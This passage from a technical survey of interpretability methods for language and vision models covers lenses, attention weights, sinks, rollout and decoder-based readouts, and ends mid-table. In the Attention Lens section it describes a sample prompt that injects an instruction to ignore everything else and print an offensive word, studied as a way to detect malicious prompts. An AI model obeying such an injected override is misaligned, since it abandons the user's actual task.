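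The study then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the last layer widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, and the feed-forward block in that layer widened it by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. The study concludes that these parts suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

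The lens results are weaker evidence for suppression than they look. They cover only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. If the lens gives all digits a low probability in earlier layers, the gap must also start near zero and will grow wherever digits become readable. This can happen because the wrong answer gains probability, without anything suppressing the right one. Patching provides some independent evidence for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one last-layer head's output from a prompt into a run with a different word or letter moved the answer away from the first prompt's count, when it should have moved the answer towards it.

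Oskin looked for suppression in ordinary text and did not find it. In each of six models, Oskin compared 100 pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. At least 95% of the time, the model's components still made a positive net contribution to the losing word, but a larger one to the winning word. Character counting may be different, but the same explanation could apply there. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every counting question, as it would if its last layer boosted "1" regardless of the correct count.

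### Words for neurons

A neuron's weights, unlike the vectors discussed so far, can be read without running the model on an input. Each neuron has a read vector, whose dot product with the layer's input determines how strongly the neuron fires, and a write vector, which the neuron multiplies by that strength and adds to the residual stream. Applying W_U to the write vector ranks the tokens that the neuron promotes. The input affects only the strength, so the ranking stays the same unless the strength is negative, which reverses it. Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction fire negatively in models with gated feed-forward layers, a common modern design.

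In 2021, Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as memories in which read vectors act as keys and write vectors as values. They extended their vocabulary readings in 2022, and Dar and colleagues applied the approach to whole weight matrices in 2023. According to *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026), later work has read values far more often than keys.

Keys are especially hard to read this way because each is written in the coordinates of its own layer, which can differ from the output's. To measure the effect, Oskin found which eight of 512 common tokens activated each neuron most strongly when placed in a text. Reading the neuron's weights through the vocabulary recovered 7% of these tokens, compared with 1.6% by chance. Oskin then replaced the vocabulary's vectors with each token's average activation at the neuron's own layer, which raised the share to 58.9% with the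 same weights and no training. The vocabulary reading's low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the weights identify a neuron's inputs.

Even the better reading works only for the strongest inputs. When used to pick 256 of the 512 tokens, it did worse than chance, mainly because the neuron's nonlinear function does not preserve the order of its inputs.

A write vector alone narrows a component's typical outputs only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because those outputs also depend on when the component fires. Oskin instead collected the predictions to which each component had contributed most. This gave coherent sets of tokens for 48% of components, mostly grammatical groups such as first names or units of measurement. But this method still relies on direct effects, so it mostly labels components in late layers and misses those that work through other components.

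### Query Lens

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each feature has a key k, which determines how active it is, and a value v, which it contributes to the sum. Researchers usually read a feature through the output layer by computing W_U v, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. For many features, especially in early layers, the top-scoring tokens have no recognizable theme.

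Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing later layers. Query Lens includes them through derivatives. Number the attention and feed-forward modules in the order in which they run, and let J_k be the Jacobian of module k's output with respect to its input. A small change to the residual stream both continues past the module and passes through it, so the module multiplies the change by I + J_k, where I is the identity. For a feature that enters just before module m, in a model with M modules, the token scores are

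value scores = W_U (I + J_M) … (I + J_(m+1)) (I + J_m) v

For example, with two modules and plain numbers for J, 0.5 and −0.2, the product is (1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.2. The 1 is the direct effect, the only term the logit lens keeps. The other terms are the effects through the first module (0.5), the second (−0.2), and both in turn (−0.1). The product is the same kind of derivative that the J-lens averages, but Query Lens applies it to one feature's vector instead of a whole activation. Standard software can compute the result in a single pass per input, without building the large matrices.

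To find out what activates a feature, Query Lens follows the key in the other direction:

key scores = kᵀ (I + J_(m−1)) … (I + J_1) E′

Each column of E′ is the change in the embedding when a candidate token replaces the current one, scaled to length 1. The replacements with the highest scores should activate the feature most.

Lee and colleagues tested both versions on features from four small models, listing the top 25 tokens each time. For the input score, they took at least 20 sentences that activate a feature, noted the token with the strongest activation in each, and counted how many of these tokens were on the list. For the output score, they increased the feature's activation after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and counted how many of the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking were on the list. The table gives the average scores in percent, first for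 the logit lens and then for Query Lens. The input scores use keys, and the output scores use values.

| Model | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8 → 39.3 | 12.6 → 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7 → 21.8 | 6.1 → 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7 → 14.1 | 7.8 → 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9 → 21.7 | 8.3 → 9.4 |

The gain is large for inputs and modest for outputs, where the confidence intervals overlap for the two largest models. Query Lens's list still omits about 85% to 91% of the tokens that a feature promotes most. Setting the feature to a well-chosen fixed value and recording which scores change came within about two points of Query Lens on outputs in every model. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on outputs, probably because it was trained on whole activations, which differ greatly from a single feature's vector.

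Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 10, how well each list fitted a single theme. Query Lens scored higher in every comparison, for example 7.0 against 5.1 for values in Qwen. However, a coherent list isn't necessarily correct, so the input and output scores are better evidence.

The benefit of Query Lens depends on depth. In the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B, with a smaller dictionary, Query Lens had an output score of 4.6% at layer 7, compared with 1.0% for the logit lens. At layer 22 the logit lens scored higher, at 18.3% against 15.6%. Little happens between layer 22 and the output, so the derivatives add little, and they make the reading noisier because they vary from one text to another. A simplified version of Query Lens that leaves out paths through more than one module did at least as well as the full version at all four layers tested.

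Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small set of directions. As evidence, they fitted linear maps in GPT-2 small from features to later layers' responses, and found that maps into the same later layer had similar column spaces. But a map's column space contains the responses, so the similarity shows that a layer writes in similar directions whichever layer the feature came from. The directions it reads would appear in the row spaces, which they did not compare.

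### Units trained to be readable

When a feature's top tokens make no sense, the feature may be muddled, or it may be a clean detector of something that has no matching token. To tell these cases apart, it helps to have units known to be clean detectors. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a 125-million-parameter model to have such units. Each feed-forward layer computes pairs of values A and B between 0 and 1, and combines them as A × B ("both") and A × (1 − B) ("A without B").

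To make the values decisive, Oskin penalized v(1 − v), which is zero when a value v is exactly 0 or 1. The average penalty is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the mean of v. A value that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the others has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A value stuck at 1 also has a penalty of 0, although it detects nothing. With this penalty alone, only 2% of the values ended up both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin then added a penalty for very low variance and let each unit learn how far to blend in an ordinary nonlinearity, and the share rose to 78%.

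The logit lens gave a recognizable category of words for only 38.7% of the feed-forward units' outputs. When Oskin also accepted readings through a tuned lens, the share rose to 65.3%. Some increase was inevitable because each unit now had two chances to be named, but the gains were concentrated in the middle layers, where the output layer's coordinates fit worst. In the last layer, only about 10% of units could be named under either lens. A mismatch in coordinates can't explain that, because the tuned lens there is almost the identity. Those units are hard to name because they make fine adjustments to many tokens at once.

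One of the unnamed signals, spread over 21 units, responds to clause and sentence boundaries, with words such as "But" and "If". It is easy to describe but corresponds to no token. These results come from a single training run of one small model. Many values also lie close to the variance threshold, so the 78% could have been quite different at another point in training.

The tuned lens also seemed to show the model's reasoning much earlier than the logit lens did. After "It was the best of times, it was the", the logit lens showed words related to the answer "worst" only in the last three of 12 layers. With the tuned lens, "worst" appeared from layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. But Oskin read the logit lens at the last position and the tuned lens at whichever position looked most relevant in each layer, which made an early match more likely for the tuned lens. The early "worst" may also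 come partly from the tuned lens itself, like "red" in the Mars example.

Units with readable outputs were not better targets for editing the model. When Oskin edited units to promote a chosen word, those whose outputs decoded to recognizable words tended to cause more side effects elsewhere (a rank correlation of 0.48). Units that fired rarely and decisively caused fewer side effects, whether or not their outputs were readable. Other researchers have found "function vectors" that steer a model even though they don't decode to relevant words.

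## Attention weights as a record of what the model uses

Researchers can plot attention weights as a heat map over the input without first decoding them. A dark cell seems to mark a word that mattered. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) notes that many studies and visualization tools still treat the weights as the influence of one token on another. But the model uses the weights only to mix vectors, so a word's influence on the answer also depends on the vectors and on what later layers do with the mixture.

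### What a weight multiplies

Let h_j be the activation that a head reads at position j. The head's output at position i is

o_i = α_i1 v_1 + α_i2 v_2 + … + α_ii v_i, where v_j = W_O W_V h_j

The attention weight α_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Below, "value vector" means v_j, the result of applying both matrices to the head's input at position j.

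A heat map shows only the attention weights α. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a name whose value vector has length 5. The comma adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the name adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The name contributes more than five times as much, although the heat map makes the comma look nine times as important.

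Attention weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because h_j no longer represents only the word at position j. In "Miles Davis plays the", a head that puts a large weight on "plays" could be retrieving information that an earlier head copied there from "Miles Davis".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights concerned an older kind of model, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a small output layer turns the average into a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

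The first test compared the attention weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with the effect of leaving the word out. On posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1.

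For the second test, they changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found some that were almost completely different. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", yet the score stayed at 0.01. An exception was that when the model detected diabetes in hospital notes, usually from a few decisive words, changing the weights did change the prediction.

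Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network weakens the correlation between attention weights and gradients, because it mixes information between words before the attention layer. When they replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between words before every attention layer except the first, so the same concern applies to them.

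Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the test with altered weights. The trained model would not have produced those weights, and the test can adjust 179 of them in an average film review while holding only one output number fixed. They argued that a fairer test is to train a complete second model to reproduce the first model's predictions while using different weights on every text. They trained such models, and on film reviews one matched the original's accuracy (an F1 score of 0.905 compared with 0.902) with very different weights, though the differences were generally less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

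They then checked whether the weights contain useful information by training a simple network that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
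| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

On three of the four medical and sentiment tasks, the original model's attention weights helped most, and the imitating model's weights were much less useful. On the fourth, classifying anemia, the two were equally good. Wiegreffe and Pinter also froze the original architecture's attention weights at equal values. On business and world news, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention for this task, so its attention weights can't explain much about how it does the task.

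The two sets of results are compatible. Trained weights do reflect which words are useful for the task, but other weights can support the same predictions, so a heat map does not establish why the model made a particular one. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods, such as gradients, for finding which inputs mattered, since they were designed to measure that.

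### Adding the length and direction of the values

The simplest correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this for BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the separator's value vectors are short, so it contributes little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

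Rarer words also had longer value vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). A heat map of the weights would therefore not show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words.

Length still ignores direction, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include it by measuring how much of the output each position accounts for:

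contribution of j = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos θ_j

where θ_j is the angle between v_j and the output o_i. The contributions add up to 1, but some can be negative. If the comma and the name in the earlier example have value vectors that point the same way, the output has length 0.59, and they contribute 15% and 85%. If the vectors point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.41, and the contributions are −22% and 122%. Weight times length gives 0.09 and 0.5 in both cases.

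Cunningham and Cirone tested a version that covers all the heads in a layer on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by different measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions worsened most when they zeroed the tokens with the largest contributions, whether positive or negative. Raw attention weights were the least accurate way to identify important tokens, and including the lengths of the value vectors improved the ranking.

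However, a contribution measures only a position's share of one attention layer's output. A small part of that output, or a part perpendicular to the rest, may decide the answer. Later layers may also erase a large part, as in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied. The formula also doesn't show which earlier words shaped the activation at position j.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention weight but passes on little information. In current language models the sink is usually the first token, even when that token only marks the start of the text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports strong sinks in 80% of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B.

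The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no position is relevant, so the leftover weight has to go somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, it never receives information from any other token. Its meaning seems to be irrelevant, since Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink to a circuit in two transformer blocks that needs no semantic content.

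Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything besides absorb weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which could otherwise make tokens' representations too similar in a deep model. Cunningham and Cirone found that the sink's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens. They think it cancels the weak, unwanted contributions that a head picks up from many positions. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

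Attention sinks can badly distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention was 87% lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at 5. At 100 tokens it was 3.7 times as high as at 5, because their sampling had made that distance coincide with the first token, which is a sink, so they excluded that measurement.

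Dropping the sink from a heat map and rescaling the remaining weights creates a different error. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to the sink, 4% to "Paris" and 1% to everything else. After rescaling, "Paris" has 80%, so a nearly inactive head looks like one that concentrates on "Paris".

Models that process images also have attention sinks. *BOS Summary* describes work that found them on image patches with little information, so a bright spot on a heat map does not necessarily mark useful information.

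### Attention rollout

A heat map from a late layer shows where that layer reads, but the activations there already contain a mixture of many input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Let A_k be the matrix of attention weights in layer k, averaged over heads. Rollout adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own activation forward, and multiplies the layers together:

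Â_k = ½ A_k + ½ I

rollout = Â_L … Â_2 Â_1

Suppose position B gives position A a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and position C gives B a weight of 0.5 in the second. After halving, the weights are 0.3 and 0.25, so the path from A through B to C has a weight of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Rollout adds up the weights of all paths from A to C.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token. At the last layer, the importance scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. For a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, they measured importance with gradients instead, and both correlations were very low (0.09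 and 0.13).

Rollout depends on strong assumptions. It treats every weight as a share of transferred information, regardless of the value vectors, and ignores what the feed-forward layers compute. It also assumes that exactly half of each activation comes from attention, although the real proportion varies. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as a summary of how attention would propagate information under these assumptions, not of how the activations actually evolve.

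The rollout map also doesn't depend on the output being explained. For a given image, a classifier's map is the same for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so it can't show why the model chose "cat" over "dog".

In text generators, later positions can read earlier ones but not the reverse, so rollout's repeated multiplication favours the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and compared it with its own method, which manipulates attention to parts of the input and records how the prediction changes. On questions about text passages, rollout found the relevant words with a mean average precision of 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for AtMan's method. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches.

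### Reading a head's matrices

Instead of measuring a head on particular texts, researchers can read its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate two questions about a head: where it reads, and what it writes when it reads there. With W_Q and W_K for the matrices that produce queries and keys, and ignoring the scaling factor,

attention score of j for i = h_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_j

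vector moved from j = (W_O W_V) h_j

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, each input h to the attention layer is a token's embedding, ignoring position and normalization. Multiplying the query-key matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides therefore gives a table of how strongly any token attends to any other. Multiplying the output-value matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token.

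These tables can explain errors that a heat map can't. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep". It makes "mind" more likely, to complete "keep … in mind", and "bay" more likely, to complete "keep … at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it also makes "bay" more likely after "in" and "mind" more likely after "at". The heat map would show attention to "keep" in all these cases but wouldn't reveal the mistake.

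"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that most heads in a one-layer model copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to produce it again. The evidence comes from the eigenvalues of each head's output-value table, where a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying. The measure is imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

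With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but depth is a more serious limit. In a model with several layers, a head computes its queries, keys and values from activations that earlier layers have already changed, so tables based on embeddings describe only part of its behaviour. The output-value table also leaves out the effects of later layers, as does any direct projection of a head's output onto the vocabulary.

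A single attention head may not be the right unit to interpret. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on artificial sequences that require several independent calculations. The models did not have to use separate heads for each calculation, because only the heads' combined output had to be right. A head that looks confusing may contribute to several calculations.

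### Attention Lens: a translator for each head

In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) turned head outputs into words by learning a new output matrix for every head. They trained 144 of these lenses for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. A lens multiplies one head's output by its matrix to give every token a score, and training brings the resulting distribution close to the model's final prediction. Each lens has about 38 million learned numbers, so the full set has about 5.5 billion, many times more than the model itself. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours per layer.

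In one example, the prompt was to correct the sentence "The apple are red". The lens for head 8 in layer 9 gave mostly punctuation and common words such as "and" and "of". When the prompt also included an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the same lens gave "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest this could help detect malicious prompts.

Each lens learns to match the whole model's prediction, so it shares the tuned lens's weakness, and its readings can include tokens that the head did nothing to cause. The common words for the harmless prompt may mean only that the head's output contained little information. Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet tested whether the lens readings matched the heads' causal effects. They suggested that a better training target might relate a head's output to the input instead of the prediction.

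As of late 2024, GPT-2 Small was still the only model with such lenses, according to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024). Pettyjohn and colleagues later trained lenses for Llama-3.3-70B that need less compute and read the output of whole attention layers.

Oskin tried to make the information that attention moves readable from the start. In the 125-million-parameter model with readable feed-forward units, the attention values were also numbers between 0 and 1, and half of them became decisive and responsive to the input. An earlier attempt to tie a head's output directly to the vocabulary had failed because the head learned to promote common tokens regardless of context.

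### Recent tests in language and vision-language models

Dangal and Shakya tested whether more attention to a word makes a language model use it more. They focused on function words (articles and prepositions) and punctuation, which might help a model carry context across a sentence. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances, so prepositions seem to matter in this model.

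Dangal and Shakya then added a constant to the attention scores of all function words and punctuation marks, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to these positions rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances and losses at others roughly cancelled out. They conclude that function words contribute through what their activations contain, not through how much attention they receive.

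The evidence for this is limited. The LLaMA tests used only two random seeds, and they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens but measured predictions at much longer distances. The models may also have already been using all the relevant information from these words, in which case extra attention would not improve predictions even if removing attention made them worse.

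Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, examined the common assumption that a model's answer to a question about an image is more trustworthy when its attention is sharply focused on one part of the image. For each answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they averaged the attention to every image patch over heads and answer tokens, then measured how spread out it was and how many separate regions it covered. Across 3,090 questions, the correlations between these measures and correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. For example, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused on one region when it was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and it wrongly answered no.

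More complicated patterns of attention did contain some information. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model scored 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions about whether an object is present, a linear probe on a single layer's activations scored 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

Despite these results, the models do appear to use the patches they attend to. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% would probably lower accuracy too, so not all of the drop is evidence that attention had picked out the right patches. Focused attention is still a poor sign of a correct answer, because a model can attend to the relevant part of an image and misinterpret it.

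Researchers can also test a connection between two positions with an attention knockout, which sets the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes that attention weight zero and rescales the others. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this method to block attention to parts of an image, but cautions that a drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the model normally relies on the blocked path. It therefore also patches in activations from a different image to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

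## Using a text or image decoder to read earlier layers

Some models have an output component much larger than an unembedding, and researchers can reuse it in the same way. Translation and speech recognition models often have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input and produces an activation at every position. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using its attention layers to read the encoder's final activations at each step. Many image generators begin with a text encoder, whose final activations guide the component that generates the image.

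To read an earlier encoder layer, a researcher gives the decoder that layer's activations instead of the final ones. If H_i stands for the activations at all positions after layer i, and the encoder has n layers, then

normal output = D(norm(H_n))

readout of layer i = D(norm(H_i))

Reading earlier layers with a decoder needs no training, like the logit lens. But an unembedding can only score tokens, while a decoder has many layers, attends to every position at once and continues from what it has already generated, so it can combine information that no single matrix could. Because it learned to produce fluent sentences or realistic pictures, it can also repair a damaged activation, complete a partial one, or invent content when the activation contains nothing it can use.

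### DecoderLens

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for encoder-decoder transformers in *DecoderLens*. They asked Flan-T5, a text model, for the capitals of 193 countries. With capitalized country names, all three sizes of the model did better when the decoder read a middle layer than when it read the last one. With lowercase names, the last layer was best.

For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter version repeated the question at layers 3 and 8 and gave Bogotá at layer 12. It then wrote "Colombians are a very friendly people" at layer 16, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and "bogota" at the last layer. The answers probably changed because the decoder can use some layers' activations better than others, not because the encoder computed the capital, lost it and computed it again. Even at layer 12, the decoder may have supplied the capital itself.

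Decoding the early layers of a translation model produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the source. One Dutch source sentence begins with the equivalent of "According to scientists" and describes an animal's plumage. The decoder produced "According to the Bible, the dead were not born" from layer 1 and "According to the scientists, this was a very dangerous disease" from layer 3. The opening words probably come from the source and the rest from the decoder, but someone who saw only the English couldn't tell which words came from which.

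Langedijk and colleagues found the clearest evidence of the decoder's own contribution in a small model they trained to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. When they gave its decoder random noise, it still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. Of the 242 possible answers in the correct format, an average of 29% satisfy a given formula. Answers read from the first two layers were right less often than that, so their correct format was not evidence that the encoder had made any progress.

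Layer 3 did better than chance overall, and its mistakes followed a pattern. It set each variable separately, to false if the formula negated that variable and to true otherwise. For a formula that requires exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to hold, it wrongly made both a and d false. Layer 4 corrected this. The mistake is better evidence about the encoder than a well-formed answer would be, because it depends on the formula.

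Decoding an earlier layer can even give a better output than decoding the last one. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) applied DecoderLens to OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper in seven low-resource languages. For five of them, an earlier encoder layer, chosen on separate recordings, gave fewer errors than the last. In Javanese, the share of wrong characters fell from 41.3% at layer 32, the last layer, to 36.1% at layer 29. The last layer's transcripts contained many Indonesian words, while those from layer 29 stayed closer to the Javanese sounds. The same decoder produced both sets of transcripts, so the difference must begin in the encoder's last layers.

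### Diffusion Lens

A diffusion model generates an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by the text encoder's activations. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from every fourth layer of two text encoders, T5 in the image generator Deep Floyd and CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2.1. People and a vision model answered questions about what the images showed. The images were meaningless unless the layer's activations first passed through the encoder's final normalization.

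In Deep Floyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Pictures from earlier layers often contained the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave a cake on a cloud. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly didn't appear until the top layers.

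Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder builds up relations and retrieves knowledge gradually. Part of the pattern follows from how they selected prompts. The main results cover only prompts whose last-layer pictures were all correct, so success had to reach 100% at the last layer. The image generator might explain why kangaroos appear at earlier layers than dik-diks, which the selection doesn't explain. It was probably trained on far fewer pictures of dik-diks, and may need a cleaner activation to draw one.

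They also found that about 80% of failures on simple prompts had a correct picture at some earlier layer, although this counts a success at any of six earlier layers and compares it with the last layer alone. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the approach to image encoders and the direct contributions of their individual parts.

### Drawing a single activation

DecoderLens and Diffusion Lens pass on the activations at all positions together, so they can't show which position held a concept. The V-Lens, which Tobias Braun, Marcus Rohrbach and Lorenzo Cavallaro presented in *The Elephant in the Question* (November 2026), reads one activation at a time. It works on unified text-and-image models, whose image generators can read the activations the models compute for text.

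Suppose the model reads "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" and correctly answers "Africa". The V-Lens takes the activation at "animal" and patches it into a second prompt, "a photo of a thing", replacing the activation at "thing". The model then generates an image of an elephant.

The activation first needs adjusting, because activations at different layers have different averages and spreads. If h comes from layer ℓ and goes into layer R, the inserted vector v is

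x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R Cx / ‖Cx‖

μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average activations at layers ℓ and R, and s_R is the typical distance of layer R's activations from their average. C multiplies each entry by its usual spread at layer R divided by its usual spread at layer ℓ. For example, if x = (2, 0.3), with usual spreads of 2 and 0.1 at layer ℓ and 1 and 1 at layer R, then Cx = (1, 3). The second entry is now the larger one because it was three times its usual spread, while the first only equaled its own. All these statistics come from ordinary text, and no part of the method learns from pictures.

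For each model, Braun and colleagues set R to the layer from which the model could draw the most of 12 common nouns, taking the latest layer if several tied. This was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL, 27 of 28 in Show-o2, 24 of 42 in SenseNova-U1 and 9 of 32 in HunyuanImage-3.0. On new questions that describe an object without naming it, the V-Lens drew the object in 33% of cases on average across the first three models, compared with 25% for copying the activation unchanged, 27% for an average Jacobian and 11% for the final normalization that Diffusion Lens uses.

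### Context, ambiguous words and unnamed objects

In the main tests, the model generated three images from each activation, and three vision models evaluated them. A reading counted as successful if at least two of the vision models identified the correct main subject in at least two of the images.

One test used pairs of questions whose descriptions end in the same word, such as "tusks" for an elephant and for a walrus. Another used an ambiguous word twice in one sentence, such as "seal" for the animal and for a piece of wax. In a third, a verb determined what "it" referred to. "A sheep and a bicycle stood in the yard" was followed by either "She sheared it" or "She pedaled it". A pair counted as correct only if both pictures were right. Half points arise because each ambiguous sentence also appeared with its two parts reversed.

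| Model | Unnamed objects (30 pairs) | Ambiguous words (20) | Pronouns (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Show-o2 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 6 | 15 | 0 |

To estimate chance, Braun and colleagues randomly swapped the two correct answers within each pair and scored the pictures again. All four models were far above chance on ambiguous words, but only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 were clearly above it on unnamed objects. For ambiguous words such as "seal", pictures have an advantage over token scores because the two kinds of seal look nothing alike.

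A second experiment traced objects through the layers using 16 questions that describe an object without naming it, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" From the activation at the last word of the description, each of the four models drew the object for about two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly. In Show-o2, the activation just before the answer produced a picture of the object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. The generator can read layer 27, because the object's name in an ordinary sentence produced the right picture in all 15 cases at both layers. Information about the object had therefore probably faded from that position by the time the model was ready to answer.

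The V-Lens also decoded objects unrelated to the text the model was writing. When Show-o2 copied a neutral sentence while following an instruction to think about a bicycle, the V-Lens decoded a bicycle from the activation at "the". Of 105 successful readings in this test, 97 were at "the". The V-Lens almost never decoded the object from the same positions when the instruction was missing or named something else.

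### Where pictures and text lenses disagree

Braun and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens to the same activations. A text lens succeeded if its top ten tokens included the first token of the object's name. Each cell of the table gives two counts of the questions for which the method found the object, first at the description's last word at layer R, then at the best later position and layer.

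| Model | Pictures | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
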